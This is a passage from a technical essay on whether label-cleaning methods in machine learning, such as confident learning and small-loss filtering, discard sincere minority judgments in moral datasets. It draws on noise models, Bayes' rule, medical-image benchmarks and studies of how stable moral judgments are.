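If $w$ is 0.95 for a rater's label "acceptable" and the network's guess is "wrong", the blended label is 5 percent "acceptable" and 95 percent "wrong". This nearly flips the label, so the dissenting rater's judgment becomes further evidence for the majority's. The mixture has only one curve for high losses, so the method treats them all as having the same cause.

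Blending also has a technical risk, because a network trained mostly on its own guesses can lower its loss by predicting the same class for everything. Arazo and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this. Researchers have since tried loss-based correction on hate-speech and emotion labels, and some filters for preference pairs similarly use the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses.

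### Scores from the course of training

An example's loss fluctuates from one epoch to the next, so other methods track each example over several epochs. In *Self-Filtering*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2022) store the predictions from the last three epochs and discard an example if the network predicted its label in one epoch and a different label in a later one. They reasoned that predictions for difficult but correctly labeled images settle as the network improves, while predictions for mislabeled images keep changing.

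This rule could treat moral dissent quite differently than the small-loss rule does. If the network consistently gives "acceptable" a probability of about 0.04, it never predicts that label, so it never switches away from it. Taken literally, the rule keeps the four dissenting labels. The labels at risk are those on questions that split opinion almost evenly, where the network's top answer may change from one epoch to the next.

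Another score, EL2N, measures the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the recorded label. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) warns that the score can be high both for mislabeled examples and for ambiguous ones with correct labels.

### When a low loss means a correct label

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) proved that the small-loss rule works under the same conditions on the noise as the first theorem about confident learning. These conditions are that each item has one true label, the noise is class-dependent, and $T_{ii} > T_{ij}$ and $T_{ii} > T_{ji}$ for every pair of different classes.

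A network that minimizes the expected loss on noisy data gives each label the probability that raters assign it to an item of that class. This probability is $T_{jj}$ for an item correctly labeled $j$, and $T_{ij}$, which is smaller, for an item of class $i$ wrongly labeled $j$. So among examples with the same recorded label, the correct ones have the lower loss. If raters label 90 percent of both kind and cruel acts correctly, a correct label of "wrong" has a loss of 0.11 and an incorrect one has a loss of 2.3. A real network only approximates these probabilities, but the order holds as long as each is off by less than half the difference between $T_{jj}$ and $T_{ij}$, which is 0.4 here.

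When Gui and colleagues switched half or more of a class's labels to another class, which broke the inequalities, some wrong labels had a lower loss than correct ones. They found that losses in different classes were not comparable, so they recommend ranking examples within each class by their average loss over training. With 40 percent noise between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, 95.0 percent of the labels their method selected were correct, compared with 90.6 percent for co-teaching.

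Ranking within classes would not help the four dissenters, because their labels have the highest loss among those marked "acceptable". If the dissenters are right about the practice, the 96 mistaken labels have the lowest loss in the dataset (0.04) and the four correct ones have the highest, which reverses the order the theorem guarantees. The theorem does not cover errors that depend on the item, which Gui and colleagues leave to future work.

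### Rare diseases

The best evidence that the small-loss rule discards correct labels comes from medical images. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten methods on seven datasets. One was DermaMNIST, which contains 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes of very unequal size. They replaced about 20 percent of the training labels with wrong ones, using a separate classifier to favor classes that the image resembled.

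Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labeled images of the largest class. In two of the smaller classes, it discarded every correctly labeled image early in training because those images had higher losses than most of the mislabeled images in the dataset. The finished model recognized none of the test images in those two classes. Overall accuracy in the last epochs was 73.1 percent, compared with 80.0 percent for ordinary training with no filter.

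A further test suggests that class size is a cause. On PathMNIST, a fairly balanced collection of tissue images, co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class. Ma and colleagues then removed images until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. Co-teaching still had higher overall accuracy but did worse than ordinary training on the small classes.

The filter is still worthwhile in some conditions. With 50 percent noise on DermaMNIST, co-teaching scored 65.7 percent overall, compared with 55.4 percent for ordinary training, although it still did worse in most individual classes.

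The researchers altered the labels in these experiments themselves, so they knew which labels were still correct and could count how many of those the filter discarded. They had no reliable answers for one collection of eye photographs with naturally occurring errors, and they declined to analyze the failure further. Moral datasets also lack reliable answers. A researcher could add random errors to one and count how many a filter catches, but this would not reveal which of the raters' original labels were mistakes. If a filter deletes a minority's judgments, there are no known correct answers to show that the deletion was wrong.

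The comparison with moral dissent is also imperfect. A rare skin disease looks different from a common one, so a network can learn to recognize it if it sees enough examples. But dissenting votes are attached to the same text as the majority's, so a network cannot learn to distinguish them from that text, however much it trains. The medical results show that a correct label can have a high loss, but not how often this happens with moral judgments.

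### What is in use now

The small-loss rule is still common. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes it as widely adopted, and the cleaning method *Step-E* (2025) sorts the entire training set by loss in every epoch and trains only on the examples with the lowest losses. Co-teaching now serves mainly as a baseline for newer methods, some of which compare an example with its nearest neighbors in the network's internal representation. DivideMix, from 2020, fits two bell curves to the losses and replaces the labels in the high-loss group with the model's guesses. ELR, also from 2020, keeps all the examples and their labels but penalizes the network for departing from its early predictions.

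Many engineers now take a large pretrained model, leave it unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, found that loss is a poor guide to which labels are wrong in this setting. In their tests on skin images, the losses of correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53 to 61 percent. They also reproduced the failure on rare diseases. When they switched 40 percent of the labels to similar conditions, co-teaching was 68 percent accurate overall but recognized no cases in three of the eight classes, including squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Co-teaching had no such problem on a more balanced set of blood cell images.

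Li and Wang advise against co-teaching on unbalanced data. When labels are likely to be switched between similar classes, they recommend keeping an example only if the classifier's prediction matches its label. A classifier trained this way recognized 56 percent of the squamous cell carcinomas, slightly more than one trained the ordinary way. Applied to moral judgments, this method is the top-answer rule, which removes minority judgments however large the minority. It can therefore remove more dissent than co-teaching, even if it helps classifiers recognize rare diseases.

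Newer methods recover only some of the correct labels that have a high loss. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) reports a test on food photographs with accompanying text, in which half the labels were wrong. About 11 percent of the correct labels had a loss above the median for the dataset. A new method that also checks the image and the text separately kept 56 percent of these labels.

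### High loss as a sign of neglect

Researchers in fairness and robustness often respond to a high loss in the opposite way, by giving the example more weight. Their standard example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A network can classify most of the pictures correctly using the background, but it then fails on the few waterbirds shown on land, which have high losses even though their labels are correct. An early method, "just train twice", trains a model, finds the examples it got wrong and gives them more weight in a second round of training.

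Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, set aside a fifth of the data and ran a trained model on it. They picked high-loss images that the model misclassified and an equal number of low-loss images that it classified correctly, then retrained the network's last layer on this balanced set. When 95 percent of the birds had their usual background, accuracy on the group the model classified least accurately rose from 71.3 to 86.9 percent, but when only 70 percent did, it fell from 84.4 to 79.7 percent. They explain that when the background is a weaker clue, a model can misclassify an image for many other reasons, so a high loss no longer identifies the minority.

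Cleaning and fairness methods rest on different assumptions about the labels. In cleaning experiments, researchers have usually corrupted labels on purpose, so many high-loss examples are mislabeled. The labels in Waterbirds are mostly reliable, so its high-loss examples are mostly correctly labeled but underrepresented cases. A moral dataset contains both careless labels and sincere minority judgments, so removing high-loss examples will discard some of the sincere judgments, and giving them more weight will reinforce some of the careless labels.

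Suppose an engineer takes the original 900 judgments and counts each label ten times if the model gave it a low probability. The four dissenting labels on the disputed practice then count as 40 against the majority's 96, and a model trained with these weights gives "acceptable" a probability of 29 percent. But the 40 careless "wrong" labels on kind acts now count as 400 against 360 correct ones, so the model also gives "wrong" a probability above 50 percent for kind acts.

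### A second try for high-loss examples

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, tried to separate the two causes. An example may have a high loss because its label is wrong, or because it belongs to an underrepresented group and the network has hardly trained on it. Their method occasionally trains on such examples and checks whether the loss falls. It ranks examples by

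$$\ell^{\star} = \tilde{\mu} - b(n),$$

where $\tilde{\mu}$ is an average of the example's recent losses that limits the influence of extreme values, and $b(n)$ is a bonus that shrinks as $n$, the number of times the method has recently selected the example, grows. An example that the method has seldom selected gets a large bonus and with it a chance to enter training. If its loss stays high after several tries, the bonus shrinks and the example drops out again.

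To test this, Xia and colleagues cut the training images for five of the ten MNIST digits to 1 percent of the original number, which left those digits with about 1 percent of all training images, and then added noise. Depending on the noise rate, the rare digits made up 0.05 to 0.12 percent of the labels that co-teaching selected and 0.37 to 0.60 percent of those selected by the better-performing version of the new method, so even the improved filter underrepresented them. At 10 percent noise, the new method's test accuracy was nearly 30 percentage points higher than the older methods'.

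A second try works for rare digits because they have a shape that the network can learn. If the method gives the four dissenting votes on the disputed practice a second try, they enter training along with the 96 majority votes on the same text. The network still cannot lower their loss below 3.2 without doing worse on the majority votes, so the method will eventually treat the dissenting votes as mistakes. A dissenting label is more likely to be kept if it is the only label on its story, because the network can memorize it, but the network can memorize a mistaken label on another story just as easily.

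The size of the bonus also matters, because a larger one lets in more wrong labels. Xia and colleagues choose it by testing different values on a validation set taken from the same noisy data. In a moral dataset, most validation labels would come from the majority, so this procedure would tend to select a bonus that suits the majority's judgments.

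## The difference between a mistaken label and a dissenting one

Whether an unusual label is a mistake depends on why the rater gave it and what the label should record. Confident learning and loss-based filters don't measure either one.

### Five reasons for the same label

Suppose raters labeling a dataset judge whether it is wrong or acceptable to leave a cat alone for a week with an automatic feeder. Most answer "wrong", but five answer "acceptable", each for a different reason.

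A rater who meant to click "wrong" but hit the other button has made a mistake, and would withdraw the label on a second look. Chew and colleagues give the example of a rater who doesn't find the remark "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" offensive but labels it offensive by accident, then corrects herself when it comes up again.

Another rater, paid by the item, clicks "acceptable" on every question without reading it. A joke or other insincere answer also doesn't express the rater's view. Such answers can overwhelm a dataset. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that an established procedure for rechecking labels attracted a lot of fraud from online workers, some of whom spent unreasonably little time on the text. On Amazon reviews, the workers' agreement was 0.014 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.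 It rose to 0.556 with four extra safeguards.

A third rater takes "alone" to mean "without other cats" and assumes that a neighbor drops in. Moral datasets often consist of short phrases, which allow such different readings. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) give the example "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a critique of Delphi, a model trained to give moral judgments. The cheeseburger could be the weapon, or the victim could be holding it. A rater will withdraw a label if the text clearly rules out her reading of it. If the text allows both readings, her label may be a good judgment of a different situation from the one the other raters judged.

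*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports on raters who judged whether one statement follows from another and explained their choices. They often disagreed because they were answering different questions about the same text. In about 13 percent of the items, raters who chose the same label had still understood the text differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that raters who gave the same type of reason usually gave the same label.

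The fourth rater believes that cats get all the water they need from dry food. Her label makes sense given that belief, and she would repeat it if asked again. She would withdraw it if she learned the facts, unless she had other reasons for it. Majorities can also hold false beliefs, and better information would then change their labels.

The last rater has read the question carefully and knows what cats need. He thinks the risk to the cat is small enough to justify the owner's trip. His label is a dissent because it reflects his judgment, and he would stand by it.

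| Reason for the label | If asked again, the rater | Given better information, the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually changes it | Withdraws it |
| Careless or insincere answer | May do either | Has no sincere view to defend |
| Different reading | Usually repeats it | Withdraws it if the text rules out that reading |
| False factual belief | Usually repeats it | Withdraws it if the belief was decisive |
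| Considered dissent | Repeats it | Keeps it |

Xu and colleagues define an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a technical fault. This definition covers slips and careless answers, but it doesn't settle how to treat labels based on false beliefs. They cite an analysis of two collections of preference pairs in which annotators disagreed on over 30 percent of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due to error alone. That proportion could be quite different for moral questions.

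### What a true label could be

Noise models assume that each example has a "true label." On a moral question, that term could mean several things, and the same dissenting label can be a mistake under one meaning but not another.

Moral realists hold that moral claims are objectively true or false. If they are right, the moral facts determine the true label, and both the dissenters and the majority can be wrong about it. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that anyone who scores a model's ethics against correct answers assumes that such facts exist and that people can know them. Philosophers dispute that assumption. Non-cognitivists think that "this is wrong" expresses an attitude and is no more true or false than an exclamation. Error theorists think that all moral claims are false because there are no objective values for them to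 describe. On either view, there is no true label for a dissenter to get wrong.

Even a committed moral realist has to work out which labels are correct. In one thought experiment, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push someone off a footbridge into its path. Some utilitarians would push, because five deaths are worse than one, while a follower of Kant would refuse to use a person merely as a means. Choosing one theory doesn't provide a labeled dataset either. *Position* (2026) notes that no shared resource records which principles each moral theory endorses or what counts as applying them correctly, so each benchmark uses its own set of norms.

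If moral claims are instead true relative to a group, the true label is what that group's norms imply, and the dataset has to specify the group. Delphi's answer to "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon" was "you shouldn't", which Talat and colleagues trace to a religious prohibition. A rater from outside the church who labels the act acceptable is mistaken if the question is about Mormon norms, but she may be correctly applying her own group's norms.

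Dissent within a group is harder to classify. If the norm is whatever most members accept, a reformer is wrong by definition until the majority agrees with her, and then she becomes right without having changed her argument. This is a standard objection to defining morality by majority opinion. A relativist can reply that the norm depends on the group's deeper principles, which most members may be misapplying, but then counting their votes is not enough to establish the norm.

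The third possibility is that the task is only to predict what most people say. The true label is then the majority's answer, which can be found without a theory of ethics. But dataset builders often ask raters for their own views instead. Suppose a rater finds it acceptable to leave the cat but knows that most people don't. She should answer "acceptable" when asked for her own view and "wrong" when asked what most people would say. Her own view looks like an error only if someone scores it as a guess about other people. Labels like hers also help with the prediction, because without them the majority looks larger than it is.

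*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) considers the argument that opinion is a reasonable target because, if there are no moral facts, social acceptability is the closest measurable thing to ethical behavior. The paper grants this, but objects that researchers often present facts about opinion as facts about ethics. Talat and colleagues add that a trained model can at best mimic the people whose judgments it learned from, as they were at the time. They also argue that a system that outputs "it's wrong" to users is prescribing behavior, even if its developers only meant to describe what people think.

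Dataset builders can avoid these questions by defining the right answer in their instructions, but the labels may then stop measuring what people care about. Kraus and Kroll describe how UCLA researchers seeking high agreement ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A rater who used the ordinary meaning of "violent" would have looked mistaken under those instructions.

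### Three explanations for a 96 to 4 split

In the earlier example, 96 of 100 raters call a disputed practice wrong and four call it acceptable. At least three situations would produce that split.

| Situation | Correct answer | Raters who sincerely think "acceptable" | Chance of a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips only | Wrong | 0% | 4% |
| Mistaken dissenters | Wrong | 4% | 0% |
| Correct dissenters | Acceptable | 4% | 0% |

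Let $s$ be the share of raters who sincerely find the practice acceptable, and $e$ the chance that a rater's label is the opposite of his or her view. The expected share of "acceptable" labels is

$$p = s(1-e) + (1-s)e.$$

This comes to 4 percent in all three situations, and also when $s$ and $e$ are both about 2 percent, so that half the unusual labels are slips and half are sincere. The formula does not include the correct answer. If each rater judges the practice once and the dataset doesn't record who gave which label, adding a million raters would give a more precise estimate of $p$ but would not show which situation produced it.

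Asking the same raters again separates slips from dissent. If the four "acceptable" labels were independent slips, each of those raters has only a 4 percent chance of giving that answer again, and the chance that all four do is about 1 in 390,000. About four of the other 96 raters will slip instead. If the four meant their answers, they will repeat them. Both rounds split about 96 to 4 in either case, so a researcher who kept only the totals could not tell slips from dissent.

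Two rounds also reveal how much of each there is. The expected share of raters who change their answer is

$$d = 2e(1-e),$$

which gives the slip rate $e$, and then $s = (p-e)/(1-2e)$. If the split stays at 96 to 4 but four of the 100 raters change their answers, both the slip rate and the share of sincere dissenters are about 2 percent.

A repeated answer is good evidence that the label was not a random slip, but weaker evidence of considered dissent. A rater will also repeat an answer if she always clicks the first option or has a false belief about the practice. Raters can also misread a text the same way twice. In another of Chew and colleagues' examples, two raters both consider sarcasm offensive, but one of them misses it in "Whatever you say, boss" every time. Asking raters for their reasons would expose some of these cases.

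No amount of asking separates mistaken dissenters from correct ones, because both give the same answers every time. Bayes' rule states the problem exactly:

$$\frac{P(\text{dissenters correct}\mid\text{labels})}{P(\text{dissenters mistaken}\mid\text{labels})} = \frac{P(\text{labels}\mid\text{dissenters correct})}{P(\text{labels}\mid\text{dissenters mistaken})}\times\frac{P(\text{dissenters correct})}{P(\text{dissenters mistaken})}.$$

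The labels are equally likely in both situations in the table, so the middle fraction is 1. Someone who gives the dissenters a one in ten chance of being right before seeing the labels should still give them one in ten afterward, however many labels there are.

If people were more likely to hold a moral view when it is true, the fraction would differ from 1 and the 96 votes would count in the majority's favor. But the votes don't show how reliable people are about the practice, so the assumption that they are reliable has to rest on something else, such as their record on similar questions.

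### Inferring values from behavior

Researchers faced a similar problem when trying to build machines that learn what people want by watching their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as two hidden parts. The reward function $R$ represents how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns those values into behavior and includes all the person's biases and errors. The machine observes only the resulting behavior, $\pi = p(R)$.

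Their first theorem states that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behavior is enough to prove it. Someone who eats an apple every day may love apples and plan well, or hate apples and plan terribly. Further observation wouldn't show which is true, because the theorem holds even with complete data on what the person would do in every situation.

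A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a person pursues certain goals competently. They would behave the same way if they had the opposite goals and a planner that pursued the opposite of whatever goals it received. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

Labels have the same symmetry. Replacing $s$ with $1-s$ and $e$ with $1-e$ leaves $p$ unchanged. The 96 to 4 split would also arise if 96 percent of raters found the practice acceptable and every rater always reported the opposite of their view. Asking again would not rule this out, since nobody would change their answer. The repeat test for slips therefore has to assume that raters report their views more often than they reverse them.

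Hardly anyone would object to that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them because they often agree on when somebody else is being irrational. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in poker with a strong hand. She may want the money and think Bob's cards are probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, because he seems confident, that he can beat her. An observer could probably tell which by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, much as a researcher can ask a rater again or ask for reasons, but interpreting this evidence also takes normative assumptions.

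The analogy is looser for correctness. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with what a person wants, but once a dissenter has confirmed and explained her label, there is little doubt about her view, only about whether she is right. Only some theories of ethics make that a question about anyone's preferences. Still, both problems stem from David Hume's argument that what ought to be cannot be derived from what is without an extra premise, and Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as an instance of that argument.

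The extra premise is also much harder to agree on. Nearly everyone accepts that a wrong click is an error. On a disputed moral question, the two sides disagree about which of them is in error, so neither side's answer can serve as a shared starting point.

The paper's most disputable claim, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture, is that absurd explanations are simpler than a realistic account of a person's goals and biases. A critic could object that the same reasoning would stop physicists from using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. But the argument about labels doesn't depend on which explanation is simplest.

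### How benchmarks define an error

To measure how well a cleaning method works, researchers have to define what counts as a wrong label. Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) built the *AQuA* benchmark from 17 datasets, including tweets labeled for hate speech against women and immigrants. They define an error as any label that differs from the item's true label. Since the true labels are unknown, they start from the recorded ones, change some on purpose and count how many of the changes each method finds. They acknowledge that some recorded labels were already wrong, and when a method flags one of these, it is counted as a false alarm.

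For datasets with several raters per item, AQuA can also use the raters' real disagreements as errors, following procedures from Chong and colleagues. To add "dissenting worker" noise, the program picks a rater at random and replaces the final label with that rater's own wherever the two differ. It repeats this with other raters until it reaches the intended noise rate. To add "dissenting label" noise, it picks disagreeing labels at random, regardless of who gave them. Chong and colleagues meant these procedures to imitate gaps in raters' training and lapses in quality control.

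That is reasonable for one of their main datasets, in which raters marked the parts of speech in tweets and experts supplied the final labels. In a moral dataset, the program might pick a rater who thinks eating meat is wrong and insert all her judgments about meat as errors. A filter would then score higher for flagging them.

In a third procedure, "crowd majority", the majority is the source of error. The procedure replaces the experts' labels with the majority vote of ordinary raters, which differed from the experts' choice for about 20 percent of the words. Counting those differences as errors requires an accepted authority on the right answers, which a disputed moral question lacks.

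AQuA's published experiments included no rater-based noise, which Goswami and colleagues left for later work. They ran 2,400 experiments with artificial changes to single labels, and confident learning consistently did worst of the four cleaning methods. On the hate-speech tweets with no noise added, confident learning lowered a classifier's F1 score from 73.6 to 65.1, while a method called CINCER raised it to 77.1. These scores are based on recorded labels, so they cannot show whether the removed labels were mistakes. Artificial noise may also make filters look better than they are. Chong and colleagues found that random changes produce unusually high losses, while the losses of human errors overlap much more with those of correct labels.

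In other tests, people decide whether a label is wrong. Chong and colleagues showed each suspicious review to five workers and counted its label as an error unless at least three of them supported it. By this rule, 541 of the 1,310 movie-review labels that confident learning had flagged were errors. For 358 of those 541, no alternative label won three votes either. In the Amazon data, one customer gave a product three stars and complained that its thin sponge would not last. The workers judged the review negative, so the neutral rating counted as an error, although the customer presumably meant it.

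The rule would count most minority views as errors if it were applied to moral labels. If 30 percent of people hold a view, at least three of five randomly chosen workers will share it only about 16 percent of the time.

An error can also be defined as a label that its own rater later rejects. Chew and colleagues compared this definition with the usual one, departure from the consensus, on inference questions whose raters had reviewed their own answers two months later. Under the consensus definition, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on the rest. When an error meant a label the rater later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. The ninefold difference is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the raters' answers. For moral data, relying on raters' reviews of their own answers lets researchers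 count errors without first deciding who is right.

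## How far agreement among raters is evidence of correctness

The argument for deleting unusual labels is good when a question is easy. Almost everyone who answers carefully then gives the same answer, so many of the other answers come from people who misread the question or clicked carelessly. The argument weakens as the number of sincere dissenters grows.

### How often a rare label is a slip

Suppose again that a share $s$ of raters sincerely hold the minority view, and that each rater has a chance $e$ of recording the opposite of his or her view. A dissenting label then comes either from a dissenter who answered as intended or from a member of the majority who slipped. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is sincere is

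$$P(\text{sincere}\mid\text{dissenting label}) = \frac{s(1-e)}{s(1-e)+(1-s)e}.$$

| Raters who sincerely dissent | Chance that a dissenting label is sincere, if 5% of answers are slips | The same, if the rater gives that answer twice | Chance for a single label, if 1% of answers are slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 78% | 50% |
| 4% | 44% | 94% | 80% |
| 20% | 83% | 99% | 96% |

A dissenting label is more likely to be sincere than a slip if the share of raters who sincerely hold the minority view is larger than the slip rate, and more likely to be a slip if that share is smaller. Among 1,000 labels with a slip rate of 5 percent and a sincere minority of 4 percent, a filter that deletes every dissenting label removes about 48 slips and 38 sincere judgments. It also misses about two slips, where dissenters accidentally gave the majority's answer.

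If a rater gives the same answer when asked again, the 44 percent rises to 94 percent, but only if a second slip is independent of the first. If raters who get a question wrong have a 30 percent chance of making the same mistake again, it rises to 71 percent.

Careless raters can do far more damage than a 5 percent slip rate would. In December 2023 an online poll reported that 20 percent of American adults under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth." The poll was opt-in, a type that recruits people through sources such as banner ads instead of choosing them at random. In January 2024 Pew Research Center asked the same question of a panel recruited by mail from randomly chosen addresses, and 3 percent of adults under 30 agreed. If the second figure is right, about 17 of every 20 people who agreed in the first poll did not mean it. Pew thinks many of them were "bogus respondents",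 who click through surveys to collect a reward. In one of Pew's own opt-in surveys, 12 percent of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero.

Random answers inflate a rare view proportionally much more than they shrink a common one. If 36 percent of respondents picked an answer by coin flip, the share who agree would rise from 3 to 20 percent, while the share who disagree would fall only from 97 to 80 percent. A moral dataset built from similar respondents could make a minority view look several times more common than it is. In that case, deleting most of the labels that express the view would make the data more accurate.

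### Asking the same moral question twice

Psychologists have measured how often people repeat their answers to moral questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Their larger study used the answers of 52 people, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

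In three of the six cases, one patient was at least as deserving on every count or nearly every count, and 99.2 to 99.7 percent of the answers favored that patient. The rare answers for the other patient were departures from the person's own usual choice. Such departures made up 0.4 to 1.0 percent of answers, which is enough to account for all the rare ones. Someone who steadily preferred the other patient would have chosen that patient every time and shown no departures. A filter that deleted the rare answers would therefore have removed almost nothing but slips.

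The study also suggests that careful people slip less than 1 percent of the time on easy questions. The participants had good records on earlier surveys and had to confirm every choice in a pop-up window, and the researchers discarded any session with a failed attention check. At a slip rate of 1 percent, a sincere minority of 4 percent would account for 80 percent of the dissenting labels. The easy comparisons contained no such minority, however, because hardly any moral view favors a patient who would gain no more years of life than the other, has waited no longer and has no dependents.

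The other three comparisons were contested, with 28 to 47 percent of answers favoring the less popular patient. People went against their usual choice in about 12 to 14 percent of their answers. Even if all of those answers had favored the less popular patient, well over half of that patient's support would still have come from people who usually chose that patient.

Most of the changes on contested comparisons were probably not slips either. Participants used the pop-up window to take back fewer than 2 percent of their choices, so wrong clicks explain few of the changes. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested that they rated the two patients about equally. If someone wavers because the choice is close, checking the answer again won't reveal a mistake.

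*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) found more instability on harder questions. The study asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas, including the footbridge case, and asked them again about a week later. On average, 14 percent switched from one side of a seven-point scale to the other, and those who switched moved by about 3.6 points. If every switch were a random slip by someone with a fixed view, about 7.6 percent of answers would be slips. At that rate, if 4 percent of raters held the minority view, only about a third of the dissenting labels would be sincere.

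That calculation favors cleaning because it assumes that nobody changed their mind. But there was little sign that participants had changed their ratings after reflection. When 241 of them answered a third time, those who had changed their ratings before were more likely to change them again. Only 16 percent said they had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas after thinking or talking about them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that the surveys themselves may be at fault, because people may take imaginary trolley dilemmas less seriously than real decisions.

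Other studies report similar figures. *Moral expansiveness short form* describes a questionnaire about which beings deserve moral concern. When 307 people took it twice, five weeks apart, their two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. The corresponding correlation for Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas was 0.66.

When people change their answers, the change alone does not show which answer to keep. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study with 404 people over three to five sessions. People departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. Some based their decisions on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Fatigue could explain this, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence of what they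 value. They may instead have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make the later answers better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which is true from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons too.

They also trained a separate model on some of each participant's choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group of participants than for the most consistent one. An improbable label can therefore come from a person who is undecided, as well as from one who made a mistake or disagrees with the majority.

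### Asking raters to check the labels

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset for testing whether anyone can tell labeling errors from legitimate variation. Four raters decided whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they read all the explanations without names attached and marked the ones that made sense. They upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 88.6 percent.

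Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the raters who gave it upheld their own explanation for it. By this definition, 14.7 percent of the 878 different labels on the 500 items were errors. They then used several methods to rank all 878 from most to least suspicious. Average precision measures how close a ranking comes to putting all the errors first, and a ranking that does so scores 100.

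| Most suspicious labels | Average precision | Errors among the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 14.7 | 15 |
| Those with a low average probability during a network's training | 22.8 | 24 |
| Those whose explanations GPT-4 found least convincing | 31.3 | 46 |
| Those that few of 100 crowd workers gave | 32.5 | 35 |
| Those that few of the four raters gave | 40.8 | 42 |
| Those whose explanations won the fewest approvals from other raters | 46.5 | 47 |

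A label's rarity is evidence of error here. Ranking labels by how few of the four raters gave them worked almost three times as well as chance at finding errors. It also beat the training-based score, which is closely related to the loss, and had a higher average precision than GPT-4, a language model that could read the raters' reasons. But somebody stood by 58 of the first 100 labels in that ranking. The best result, 50.4, came from ranking by rarity and breaking ties with the training-based score, so that score adds some information to a simple count.

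Checking labels with other raters catches many errors, but it also rejects labels that the people who assigned them still defend. Of the 153 "neither" labels that failed at least one of the two checks, 92 failed because the other raters rejected an explanation that its writer still accepted.

These results may not carry over to moral questions. The 500 items came from a collection of pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the sample contains few slips on easy items. The raters also saw each other's arguments before reviewing their own labels, and some may have withdrawn a label because an argument persuaded them rather than because they had made a slip.

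*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tried to replace the human raters with four openly available language models. Each model wrote explanations for every possible label, then scored how well each explanation supported its label. The best average precision was 26.8, between those of the training-based score and GPT-4. All these models are much weaker than those available in late 2026, so a current model would probably do better.

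Zuo and colleagues also removed the labels that the models had rejected and trained two small networks on the rest to predict how 100 crowd workers had answered similar questions. Removal raised the F1 score in all 24 combinations of network and checking method, so judged by F1 alone, cleaning worked every time. In 23 of the 24, however, the predictions matched the spread of the crowd's answers less closely than they did with no removal.

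Removing the labels that the human raters themselves had withdrawn made both measures worse. This may be because crowd workers misread the same sentences in the same ways, so the withdrawn labels helped predict their answers. Zuo and colleagues warn that their method could inherit the language models' biases and marginalize minority perspectives, and they suggest keeping low-scoring labels for further review.

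The best-known check of automatic cleaning relies on consensus. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran confident learning on ten widely used datasets and had five online workers vote on flagged examples, under the same rule that Chong and colleagues later used. The votes confirmed 51 percent of the flags on average, ranging from 15 of 100 for handwritten digits to 275 of 307 for sound recordings.

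This is good evidence that the filter finds real mistakes in the labels of pictures and sounds, and that a person should look before anything is deleted. It is weaker evidence on questions of judgment. For movie reviews, the workers confirmed 725 of 1,310 flags, but a majority favored the opposite label in only 173 of those cases, and there was no majority in the other 552. In Chong and colleagues' recheck, the number of confirmed errors fell to 541. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that a correction was sometimes wrong even when all five workers agreed on it.

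### When a majority is more reliable than its members

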